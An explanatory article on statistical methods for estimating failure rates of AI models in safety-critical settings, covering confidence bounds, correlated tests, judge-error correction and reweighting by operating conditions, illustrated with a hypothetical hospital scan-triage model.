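# Statistical reliability analysis of AI models for risk management in safety-critical use

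## What it means to say that an AI model is reliable

The reliability of an AI model is the probability that it performs its task without failing, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. Engineers have long estimated such probabilities for mechanical and electronic parts, and for software since the early 1970s. The same statistics apply to models that read medical scans, drive cars or operate other programs, where an error can injure someone. The usual measure of a model is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that it answered correctly. A hospital or car maker also has to know how often the model will fail in its own setting, how far to trust that estimate, and what to do before a failure hurts anyone.

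Managing risk proactively means acting on an estimated failure rate before an accident happens. The alternative is to wait for an accident, find its cause and repair the design. Leveson (2003) calls this "fly-fix-fly" in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*. It has worked well in commercial aviation, because aircraft designs change slowly and old lessons stay valid. It worked less well for the US Air Force's Atlas F missiles, four of which blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet of 71 becoming operational. Fly-fix-fly is also less suited to an AI model that its developer replaces every few months, because lessons from one version may not apply to the next.

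### The basic terms

A hypothetical hospital runs a model on head CT scans. The model is meant to flag any scan that shows bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist looks at that scan first. The model fails when it misses a bleed.

A *demand* is one complete task or input given to a system, on which it succeeds or fails. In the hospital, a demand is one scan of a patient who has a bleed, because only those scans have a bleed to miss. A *failure* is an outcome or action that breaks a requirement stated before testing. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to excuse a missed bleed afterwards as one that nobody could have seen. False alarms on healthy scans also take up time, but they are a different kind of failure with their own rate.

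Someone also has to decide, for each scan, whether a failure occurred. Software engineers call the procedure for deciding this the oracle. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) strictly separates the oracle from the failure itself, because the oracle can be wrong. If the hospital relies on two radiologists to determine which patients had bleeds, a bleed that both overlook is never counted.

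The *probability of failure on demand*, written p, is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from its use. It suits systems that act only when called on. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its original target was a p below 1 in 10,000. When people doubted that this could be demonstrated, a new analysis of the whole reactor showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough.

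A flight control system works continuously, so engineers measure its reliability with a *failure rate*, the number of failures per unit of exposure. Littlewood cites a requirement of fewer than one failure per billion hours for flight-critical electronics in civil aircraft. Converting between the two measures requires knowing how often demands arrive. If the hospital sees 20 patients with bleeds a week and p is 1%, the model misses one bleed every five weeks on average.

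*Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Hours are often a poor unit for AI. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest counting calls to an algorithm, or miles for a self-driving car. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add hours spent on tasks and calls to software tools. Their figures from Californian road tests between December 2017 and November 2019 show why failure counts should be divided by exposure. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate was seven times higher, at 0.593 events per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. News reports of accidents usually don't give the exposure. Hong and colleagues found 72 reliability-related cases in a public database of AI incidents, 29 of them involving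 deaths or injuries, but a failure rate can't be calculated from these counts alone.

Two more terms describe the conditions of use. The *operating envelope* is the set of users, inputs and surroundings for which someone makes a reliability claim: say, adults in the emergency department, scanned on either of two machines. The *operational profile* gives the probabilities with which the different kinds of demand occur in actual use. Zhao writes the link between profile and failure probability as a sum over all possible demands x:

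p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. In practice, analysts group similar demands. If 80% of the hospital's bleeds are large and 20% are small, and the model misses 0.5% of the large ones and 3% of the small ones, then p = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. In a clinic where half the bleeds are small, the same model has a p of 1.75%. This is why Zhao calls reliability a property of the software and its user together.

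### Why a fixed program fails at random

Probability can seem out of place in describing software reliability, because a finished program does not wear out and an ordinary one gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. Early advocates of software reliability statistics often met this objection. A pioneer interviewed for *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that many experts believed software failed deterministically, and that contractors said their own software did not fail at all.

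According to Littlewood, a program's failures are uncertain because nobody knows which inputs will make it fail or which inputs it will receive next. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) illustrates this with a small safety monitor that is correct for every input below 50 and may be faulty from 50 upward. Small inputs are far more common than large ones, so only about one input in 176 is 50 or above, and any fault there affects at most 0.6% of runs. The program is deterministic, so its failure probability comes entirely from which inputs it happens to receive.

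Judging a system's reliability therefore requires knowing how often it will fail as well as how it can fail. Ray and Thakkar describe a cockpit alarm for approaching terrain, in which testers discover a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the warning sound too late. The discovery proves that the fault exists, but a regulator also has to know how often aircraft in the fleet meet that combination. Counting faults does not help much either, because some cause failures far more often than others. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of those faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years removes 0.2.

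A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable token, but its answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 80 different texts among 1,000 answers to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

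The cause was traffic on the server. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model chooses. After He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly. Most users of a commercial model cannot make this change. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models do not even accept temperature 0, and cites evidence that accuracy can shift by a few points when a test is repeated at fixed settings.

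This does not require a new definition. Ray and Thakkar treat the random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws, as one more input, so p averages over the draws as well as the demands. Answers can vary without being wrong, since both birthplaces are correct, and a model that missed the same bleed every time would be repeatable but of no use to the patient.

### From one demand to many

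A p of 1% sounds small until one asks about a run of demands. Suppose each demand comes from the same operational profile and the outcome of one has no influence on another. The chance of success on the first is 1 − p, on the first two (1 − p) × (1 − p), and on N in a row

R(N) = (1 − p)^N

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability this way, as the probability of no failure over a specified number of future tasks. For the hospital, with p = 1% and N = 100, that probability is 0.99^100, so the model has about a 37% chance of detecting all 100 bleeds in a five-week period.

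| Probability of failure on demand | No failure in 10 demands | No failure in 100 | No failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose all the misses come from a scanner that loses its calibration in one five-week period out of ten, and that the model misses 10% of bleeds during that period and none otherwise. The average is still 1%, but the chance of five weeks without a miss is now 90%, and the remaining period in ten brings about ten missed bleeds. The average p does not show whether misses occur singly or in clusters like this one.

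Independence is easiest to defend when the system returns to the same state between demands. The international safety standard IEC 61508 relies on such a model of software runs, and *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that the approach has been used successfully to assess protection systems at British nuclear plants. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their formula to language models that begin each task in a fresh session. They exclude agents that carry memory between tasks, because an early mistake can then cause later ones. The formula also treats p as known, but testing gives only an uncertain estimate of it.

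### Accuracy, safety and security

Accuracy is the proportion of correct outputs on a given dataset. It measures past performance, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that the dataset may not resemble the inputs that arrive after deployment. The dataset can also mix demands, which are the cases where the model needs to act, with other cases. If one head scan in twenty shows a bleed, a model that never flags anything is 95% accurate but fails on every demand.

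Safety concerns harm, and a reliable system can still be unsafe. Leveson describes a missile silo whose lift had counterweights designed only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. Nobody had considered that in peacetime the missile would have to come back down still fuelled. On the first such descent, the lift held until the last five feet, then dropped the missile, and the explosion destroyed the silo. A reliability figure for raising missiles, however good, would not have revealed this danger. More generally, Leveson points out that serious accidents have happened while every component worked as specified, so an analysis of failures alone will miss them.

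Conversely, a system can fail often without causing harm. Suppose the hospital also requires a result within five minutes, and the software crashes on one scan in five, but each crash sends the scan straight to a waiting radiologist. The software is unreliable by that requirement, but its crashes put no patient at risk.

Security differs from both because it involves an attacker. An operational profile describes how often ordinary use produces a given input. An attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can send it repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary use offers no protection. Zhao therefore treats reliability estimates as support for safety and security arguments, which still need their own analysis of hazards and threats.

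### What a reliability claim has to contain

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. For the hospital, a failure is a bleed that the model did not flag. The envelope is adults in the emergency department on the two named scanners. The evidence is a count of misses on scans from that setting, followed by records from use. If any of the three is missing, a 1% failure rate is meaningless, because it could refer to any error, any patients, or a test that nobody can examine. A developer can set out all three in a model card, the short document that accompanies a model.

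People will disagree most about how to define failure. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable conduct, such as unauthorised actions or breaches of privacy, as well as wrong results. For models that write out their reasoning, they also count a correct answer that follows an invalid argument as a failure. That rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may write the argument after it has reached its answer. They count it as a success when a model detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. This makes sense in the hospital only if someone reads the scan promptly, so the requirement has to include the handover.

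Evidence of reliability also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues tie it to the exact configuration tested, and ask for a fresh test of the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. If the hospital buys a third scanner, its old figures do not cover the new machine.

Hong and colleagues arrange the statistical work behind such a claim in a framework they call SMART, after the initials of its five parts:

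- **S**tructure of the system: the scanner, the model, the software between them and the radiologist's work queue.
- **M**etrics of reliability: here, misses per hundred bleeds.
- **A**nalysis of failure causes: thin bleeds, for instance, or patients who moved during the scan.
- **R**eliability assessment: modelling the failures, estimating how often they occur and predicting future ones.
- **T**est planning: choosing which scans to test, and how many, so that the data can support the estimate.

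## Estimating a failure probability from test results

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,100 past scans of patients who had a bleed, and the model misses 11 of them. The observed failure rate is 11/1,100, or 1.0%. Another 1,100 scans from the same department would probably give a different count, perhaps 7 or 15, even if the model stayed the same. The hospital therefore needs the range of failure probabilities consistent with its result. The upper end matters most, because it shows how bad the model could plausibly be.

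### From a count to an interval

Assume that each scan is an independent draw from the operational profile, so that the model has the same probability p of failing on every draw. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k misses in n scans is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans from n. The formula gives the probability of a count when p is known. The hospital knows the count but not p, so it has to estimate p from the count.

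The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives a range for the true miss probability p by checking which values fit the test result. Suppose a model misses 11 of 1,100 scans. If p were 1.78%, a test of this size would produce 11 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time, so higher values fit the result badly. If p were 0.50%, it would produce 11 or more misses only 2.5% of the time, so lower values also fit badly. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The 95% means that, over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true p.

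A safety claim usually needs only the upper end of a confidence interval. An *upper confidence bound* is a value calculated from test data by a method whose results exceed the true failure probability in a stated share of repeated tests. Putting the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side gives the hospital a 95% upper bound of 1.65%.

Bayesian statistics gives a range with a more direct meaning. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible for p before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

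Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

For the hospital this is Beta(12, 1,090), which has a mean of 12/1,102, or 1.09%, and the middle 95% of its area between 0.56% and 1.78%. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying in that range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives both formulas, and each takes a line or two of code.

The posterior mean is also the chance of failure on the next demand, averaged over the tester's uncertainty about p. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The estimate for the sensor with no misses is above zero, but it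 is an average, and the upper bound for that sensor is about three times as high.

### What a clean test shows

The formula for a run of demands, (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that a model passes n independent tests without a failure. To find the 95% upper bound after a clean test, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Engineers often call this approximation the rule of three.

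| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Three hundred tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below 1%. A model that fails once in 200 demands would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to 1.6%. Engineers require much lower failure rates of reactors and aircraft, and demonstrating those rates takes correspondingly more tests.

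The choice of prior has little effect when there are 11 failures, but a large effect when there are none. After 300 tests without a failure, the uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 0.99%, almost the same as the result of the formula above. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.64%. Neither prior is wrong, so anyone who reports a Bayesian bound from tests without failures should say which one they used.

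### Why the usual error bars mislead

Most published error bars on benchmark scores come from a simpler formula. It takes the observed rate p̂, computes a standard error, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. For the hospital, it gives an interval of 0.41% to 1.59%. The exact upper end was 1.78%, so the approximation makes the model look safer than the data justify. When failures are rare, the distribution of the failure count has a long tail on the high side, which a symmetrical interval ignores. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of exactly 0%, whether the test had ten items or ten thousand.

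To measure how often such error bars miss the true value, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results from models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The intervals also failed on real data from a 20-question test of tool use, where some extended past 100% and others had zero width.

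The simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so most of those models failed often. The approximation does far worse for a model that rarely fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 items has a 37% chance of showing no failures. When that happens, the interval shrinks to the single value zero and excludes the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

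Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the normal approximation, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Their advice is good for ranking models, but in a safety claim a bound that is slightly too high does less harm than one that is too low, which is a reason to keep Clopper-Pearson. They warn against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, but when failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of items. The hospital's approximate upper bound was too low even with 1,100 scans.

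### Tests that repeat or resemble each other

All the formulas so far count each test as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a developer has only 100 questions and runs each of them ten times. The 1,000 results are not independent, because a model that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again. The intra-question correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale from 0, where runs of the same question are unrelated, to 1, where they always agree. With m runs per question, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information is

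n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and m = 10, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 182 independent tests. Repeating the 100 questions more times cannot raise this number above 100/0.5 = 200.

The correction also matters when no run fails. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.3% when they are counted as 1,000 independent tests, but roughly 1.6% when they are counted as 182. The developer can't be confident in the 1.6% figure, because results with no failures contain no information about how failures cluster. The cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1 and count 100 tests, which gives a bound of 3%. The same reasoning applies if the hospital's 1,100 scans include several from the same patient.

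Different questions can also be related, for example when several ask about the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a method from the social sciences to such groups, or clusters. It starts with the simple standard error, SE, and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two questions from the same cluster, and s̄ is the average score over the whole test. If the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out and the simple standard error remains. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing a benchmark's number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered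 to the simple standard error gives the number of independent questions that would produce the same clustered standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |

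DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less information, so the number of questions alone can be a poor guide to precision.

Miller also divides the variance of an average score into two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from the model answering the same question differently each time. Repeating questions reduces only the second part. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. New questions reduce both parts, so adding them is usually better than repeating old ones when the budget allows.

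The clustered formula still relies on the central limit theorem, so it needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too short in simulations with few questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached the stated coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured this method because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. When the simulated accuracies did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. For larger tests, the Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors from a table of per-question results.

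### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The choice of questions adds uncertainty to a claim about new questions, but not to a claim about the benchmark itself. Suppose a model always gets the same 160 questions right on a 200-question benchmark and always gets the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 80%. Its accuracy on new questions of the same kind could be anywhere from about 74% to 85%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

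In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The paper distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to them. A hospital needs to know generalized accuracy, because its future patients are not in the test set.

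To estimate generalized accuracy, they use a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that evaluators of AI seldom apply. In its simplest form, such a model describes the probability p_ij that AI system j answers question i correctly:

log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = a_j + u_i, with u_i drawn from Normal(0, σ²)

The left side is the log-odds, which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. On the right side, a_j is the ability of system j, u_i is how easy question i is, and σ measures how much questions differ in easiness. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed quantity and the questions as random draws from a population. Averaging the predicted probability over that population gives the system's generalized accuracy.

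Other evaluators fit the same kind of model to data arranged differently. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random term for each prompt because its tests repeat prompts under several conditions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) includes a fixed term for each language model and each yes-or-no question, and a random term for each of the 200 papers the questions were about.

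Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual formula of standard deviation divided by √n gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions, but the mixed model gave similar estimates with narrower intervals. The choice of measure can also change a ranking, since two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

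The statistical model also showed whether errors were concentrated on particular questions or scattered across attempts. A set of the tested language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguin data and the other about logical fallacies. Their success varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while on the fallacy task they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. This difference matters for risk management because testers can find and list questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. Scattered errors are harder to anticipate, though asking the model the same question twice may reveal them.

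On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty that the model estimated. A test designer who picks "hard" cases by intuition may therefore miss the ones on which the AI fails.

The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, chiefly that question difficulty follows the assumed distribution. Benchmark questions are also rarely a random sample of any larger population. Even a good estimate of generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. A claim about one hospital still requires weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs there.

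### Groups with few tests

Tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results for some kinds of task. They could analyse each group separately and accept very wide intervals, or combine all the groups and ignore the differences between them. *Partial pooling* lies between these: it estimates several groups together so that groups with little data borrow information from the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, apply it to AI evaluations. For group j, with n_j tests, their basic model is

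correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

log( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". Each group has its own success probability, drawn from a shared distribution with centre μ and spread σ. The software estimates μ and σ from all groups at once. Estimates for small groups move towards the centre, which statisticians call shrinkage. Estimates for large groups hardly move, because their own data outweigh the shared information.

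A simplified example shows how much pooling helps. Suppose the hospital's model misses none of 15 bleeds from a newly added clinic. Those results alone give a 95% upper bound of 18% on the clinic's miss rate, which is too high to be useful. Suppose also that miss rates at many similar clinics follow a Beta(2, 198) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. Updating this distribution with the 15 results gives Beta(2, 213), with a mean of 0.9% and a 95% upper bound of 2.2%. If the model had missed one of the 15 bleeds, the clinic's raw miss rate would be 6.7%, but the pooled estimate would be only 1.4%.

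The gain depends on the new clinic resembling the others. If it mostly scans children and the true miss rate there is 7%, the model has a one-in-three chance of passing all 15 scans, and the pooled estimate would still be below 1%. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general complaint about priors by arguing that a Bayesian analysis at least states its assumptions where others can criticise them. Some of their own defaults need such criticism. In their examples, the prior for the spread σ between groups is so narrow that, around a typical failure rate of 1%, it puts most groups between about 0.9% and 1.1%. Only a large dataset can override this prior.

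With plenty of data, HiBayES mainly changes how results from different groups are combined into an overall estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84% respectively. A plain average over all the questions gives about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two groups. Neither overall figure predicts the success rate for a user whose work is 90% coding.

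Luettgau and colleagues also analysed GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model, which assumes one success rate for each combination of settings, fitted these results poorly. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own rate, fitted them better. Here ρ is close to 1, so ten attempts at a GAIA task give little more information than one.

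The framework's rule that two models are equivalent when one model's interval lies inside the other's is unsafe for approving a system. With a uniform prior and 15 tests without a failure, a model's interval runs from 0 to about 17%, which contains the hospital model's interval of 0.56% to 1.78%. The rule would therefore treat a model tested 15 times as equivalent to one tested on 1,100 scans.

### When the judge makes mistakes

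The analysis so far assumes that the testers classify every result correctly. Testers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. With this judge, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 87%. Grading more answers makes these scores more precise but does not correct their bias.

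For failure rates, let d be the share of real failures that the judge detects and f the share of successes that it wrongly flags as failures. The flagged rate r and the true failure probability p are related by

r = d·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (r − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. Testers estimate d and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have graded.

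Suppose a judge seems very good, flagging d = 90% of failures and only f = 2% of correct outputs, and the model fails on 1% of demands. The judge flags 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88% of outputs, nearly three times the true failure rate, and about two thirds of those flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate: (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. But if the testers had estimated f as 1.5%, they would have computed a failure rate of 1.56%, and if they had estimated it as 2.5%, they would have computed 0.43%.

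Lee and colleagues therefore build the uncertainty of the calibration into the interval. In the notation above, with n judged outputs, and m₀ failures and m₁ successes in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + p²·d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₁ ] / (d − f)²

In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, the correction removed most of the bias for all six models tested. But the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and the same number of human labels used alone would have given a more precise estimate than any of the seven AI judges.

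When failures are rare, the last term in the bracket limits the precision of the estimate. With f = 2% and 200 successes in the calibration set, it contributes a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the 1% failure rate the testers want to measure. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 human-graded successes, and people who graded that many outputs directly would get a tighter estimate without any judge. It is more practical for people to check every output the judge flags. For 10,000 outputs, they would check 288, confirming 90 failures and discarding 198 false alarms. The testers would still have to estimate how many failures the judge did not flag.

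Lee and colleagues show that an old calibration set can be reused for a new model with a different accuracy, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail badly. The study measures judges by d − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In one biology comparison, shared calibration led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. Because the formula divides by d − f, a mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate more when the judge is weak. A developer who replaces a model therefore needs new human labels for the new model before trusting the judge's count.

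All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the hospital's two radiologists overlooked ten faint bleeds, and the model missed eight of the ten for the same reason. The model then actually missed 19 of 1,110 bleeds, or 1.7% instead of 1.0%, and no reanalysis of the original labels would reveal the difference. Follow-up scans and later diagnoses would identify some of those ten patients, so the hospital should collect these records before it calculates a failure rate.

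## How failure rates differ between operating conditions

The hospital's model missed 11 of 1,100 bleeds, an overall rate of 1.0%. Suppose 1,000 of those bleeds appeared on scans from fixed CT scanners and 100 on scans from portable ones, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. If the model missed 5 bleeds on the fixed scanners and 6 on the portable ones, its miss rates were 0.5% and 6%. The overall 1.0% is the right estimate only for a hospital with the same mix as the test set, where one bleed in eleven appears on a portable scan.

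### Reweighting by the operational profile

To predict the failure rate for a different mix, an analyst divides the demands into *subdomains*, groups of demands treated as alike in difficulty, each with its own failure probability. Every demand belongs to exactly one. The overall rate is then an average weighted by the operational profile, as in the example of large and small bleeds:

p = Σ w_k p_k

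Here w_k is the share of demands that fall in subdomain k, and p_k is the failure probability there. For a hospital with 40% portable scans,

p = 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 6% = 2.7%

This is nearly three times the pooled figure, for the same model and the same test data.

The weights must be shares of demands, which here are scans that show a bleed. If 40% of all scans come from portable scanners but bleeds are twice as common on those scans as on the rest, portable scanners account for 57% of the bleeds, and the expected miss rate rises to 3.6%.

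The 2.7% is also uncertain because it depends heavily on only 100 portable scans. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.2% to 1.2% for the fixed scanners and 2.2% to 12.6% for the portable ones. Even if the fixed rate were 0.5%, the hospital's overall miss rate could be from 1.2% to 5.3%. Testing more fixed scans would barely narrow this range. For a given total, the weighted estimate is most precise when the number of tests in each subdomain is proportional to w_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)). With 1,100 scans, that means about 760 portable and 340 fixed, which would reduce the standard error from 0.96 to 0.41 percentage points.

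Analysts also have to choose the subdomains. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, developers who apply to sell these devices divide their results by patient characteristics such as age and sex, by scanner and imaging protocol, and by the type or size of the disease. Finer divisions make each group more uniform but leave fewer tests in it. Ten scanner models, five age bands and four types of bleed make 200 subdomains, so 1,100 scans would provide an average of five or six each. Five tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Researchers have built one reliability method that generates extra test inputs for each subdomain and another that uses information from related subdomains.

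### Thousands of cells with generated tests

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate λ, the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input. They divide the input space into tiny cells and generate test inputs for each one.

Generated inputs are useful only if someone knows their correct labels. The method relies on an earlier finding that, in common image datasets, examples with different labels are always at least a distance of 2r apart. The distance r is usually three to seven times the size of the image changes used in robustness tests. A small enough cell should therefore have a single correct label. The method checks that the model gives this label, not just that its answers stay the same.

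Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two classes, such as red and green traffic lights. The assessment has five steps:

1. Estimate r from the closest points with different labels, and divide the square into smaller cells. Here r was 0.004013, so they used cells 0.004 wide, in a grid of 250 × 250.
2. Estimate the probability Op_i that an input in actual use falls in cell i. They place a small smooth hump over each recorded data point, add up the humps, and multiply the height at the cell's centre by the cell's area. This step, called kernel density estimation, needs no labels.
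3. Choose the correct label for each cell. If its data points share a label, use that label. If they have different labels, assume that the classifier always fails there. If the cell is empty, take the classifier's most common answer to random points in the cell as correct.
4. Draw random points from each cell and measure the share that the classifier mislabels, λ_i.
5. Combine the cells: λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

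Both Op_i and λ_i are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to λ. If all of them are independent, its variance is

Var(λ) = Σ [ λ_i² Var(Op_i) + Op_i² Var(λ_i) + Var(Op_i) Var(λ_i) ]

Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify. The weights have to add up to 1, for example, so overestimating one means underestimating others.

In the Siemens example, the average failure rate was 0.30% with all cells weighted equally and 0.49% with cells weighted by use. The classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The published 97.5% upper bound is barely above the estimate, apparently because the calculation left out a square root. Applying the paper's own formula to its reported variance gives a bound of about 0.88%.

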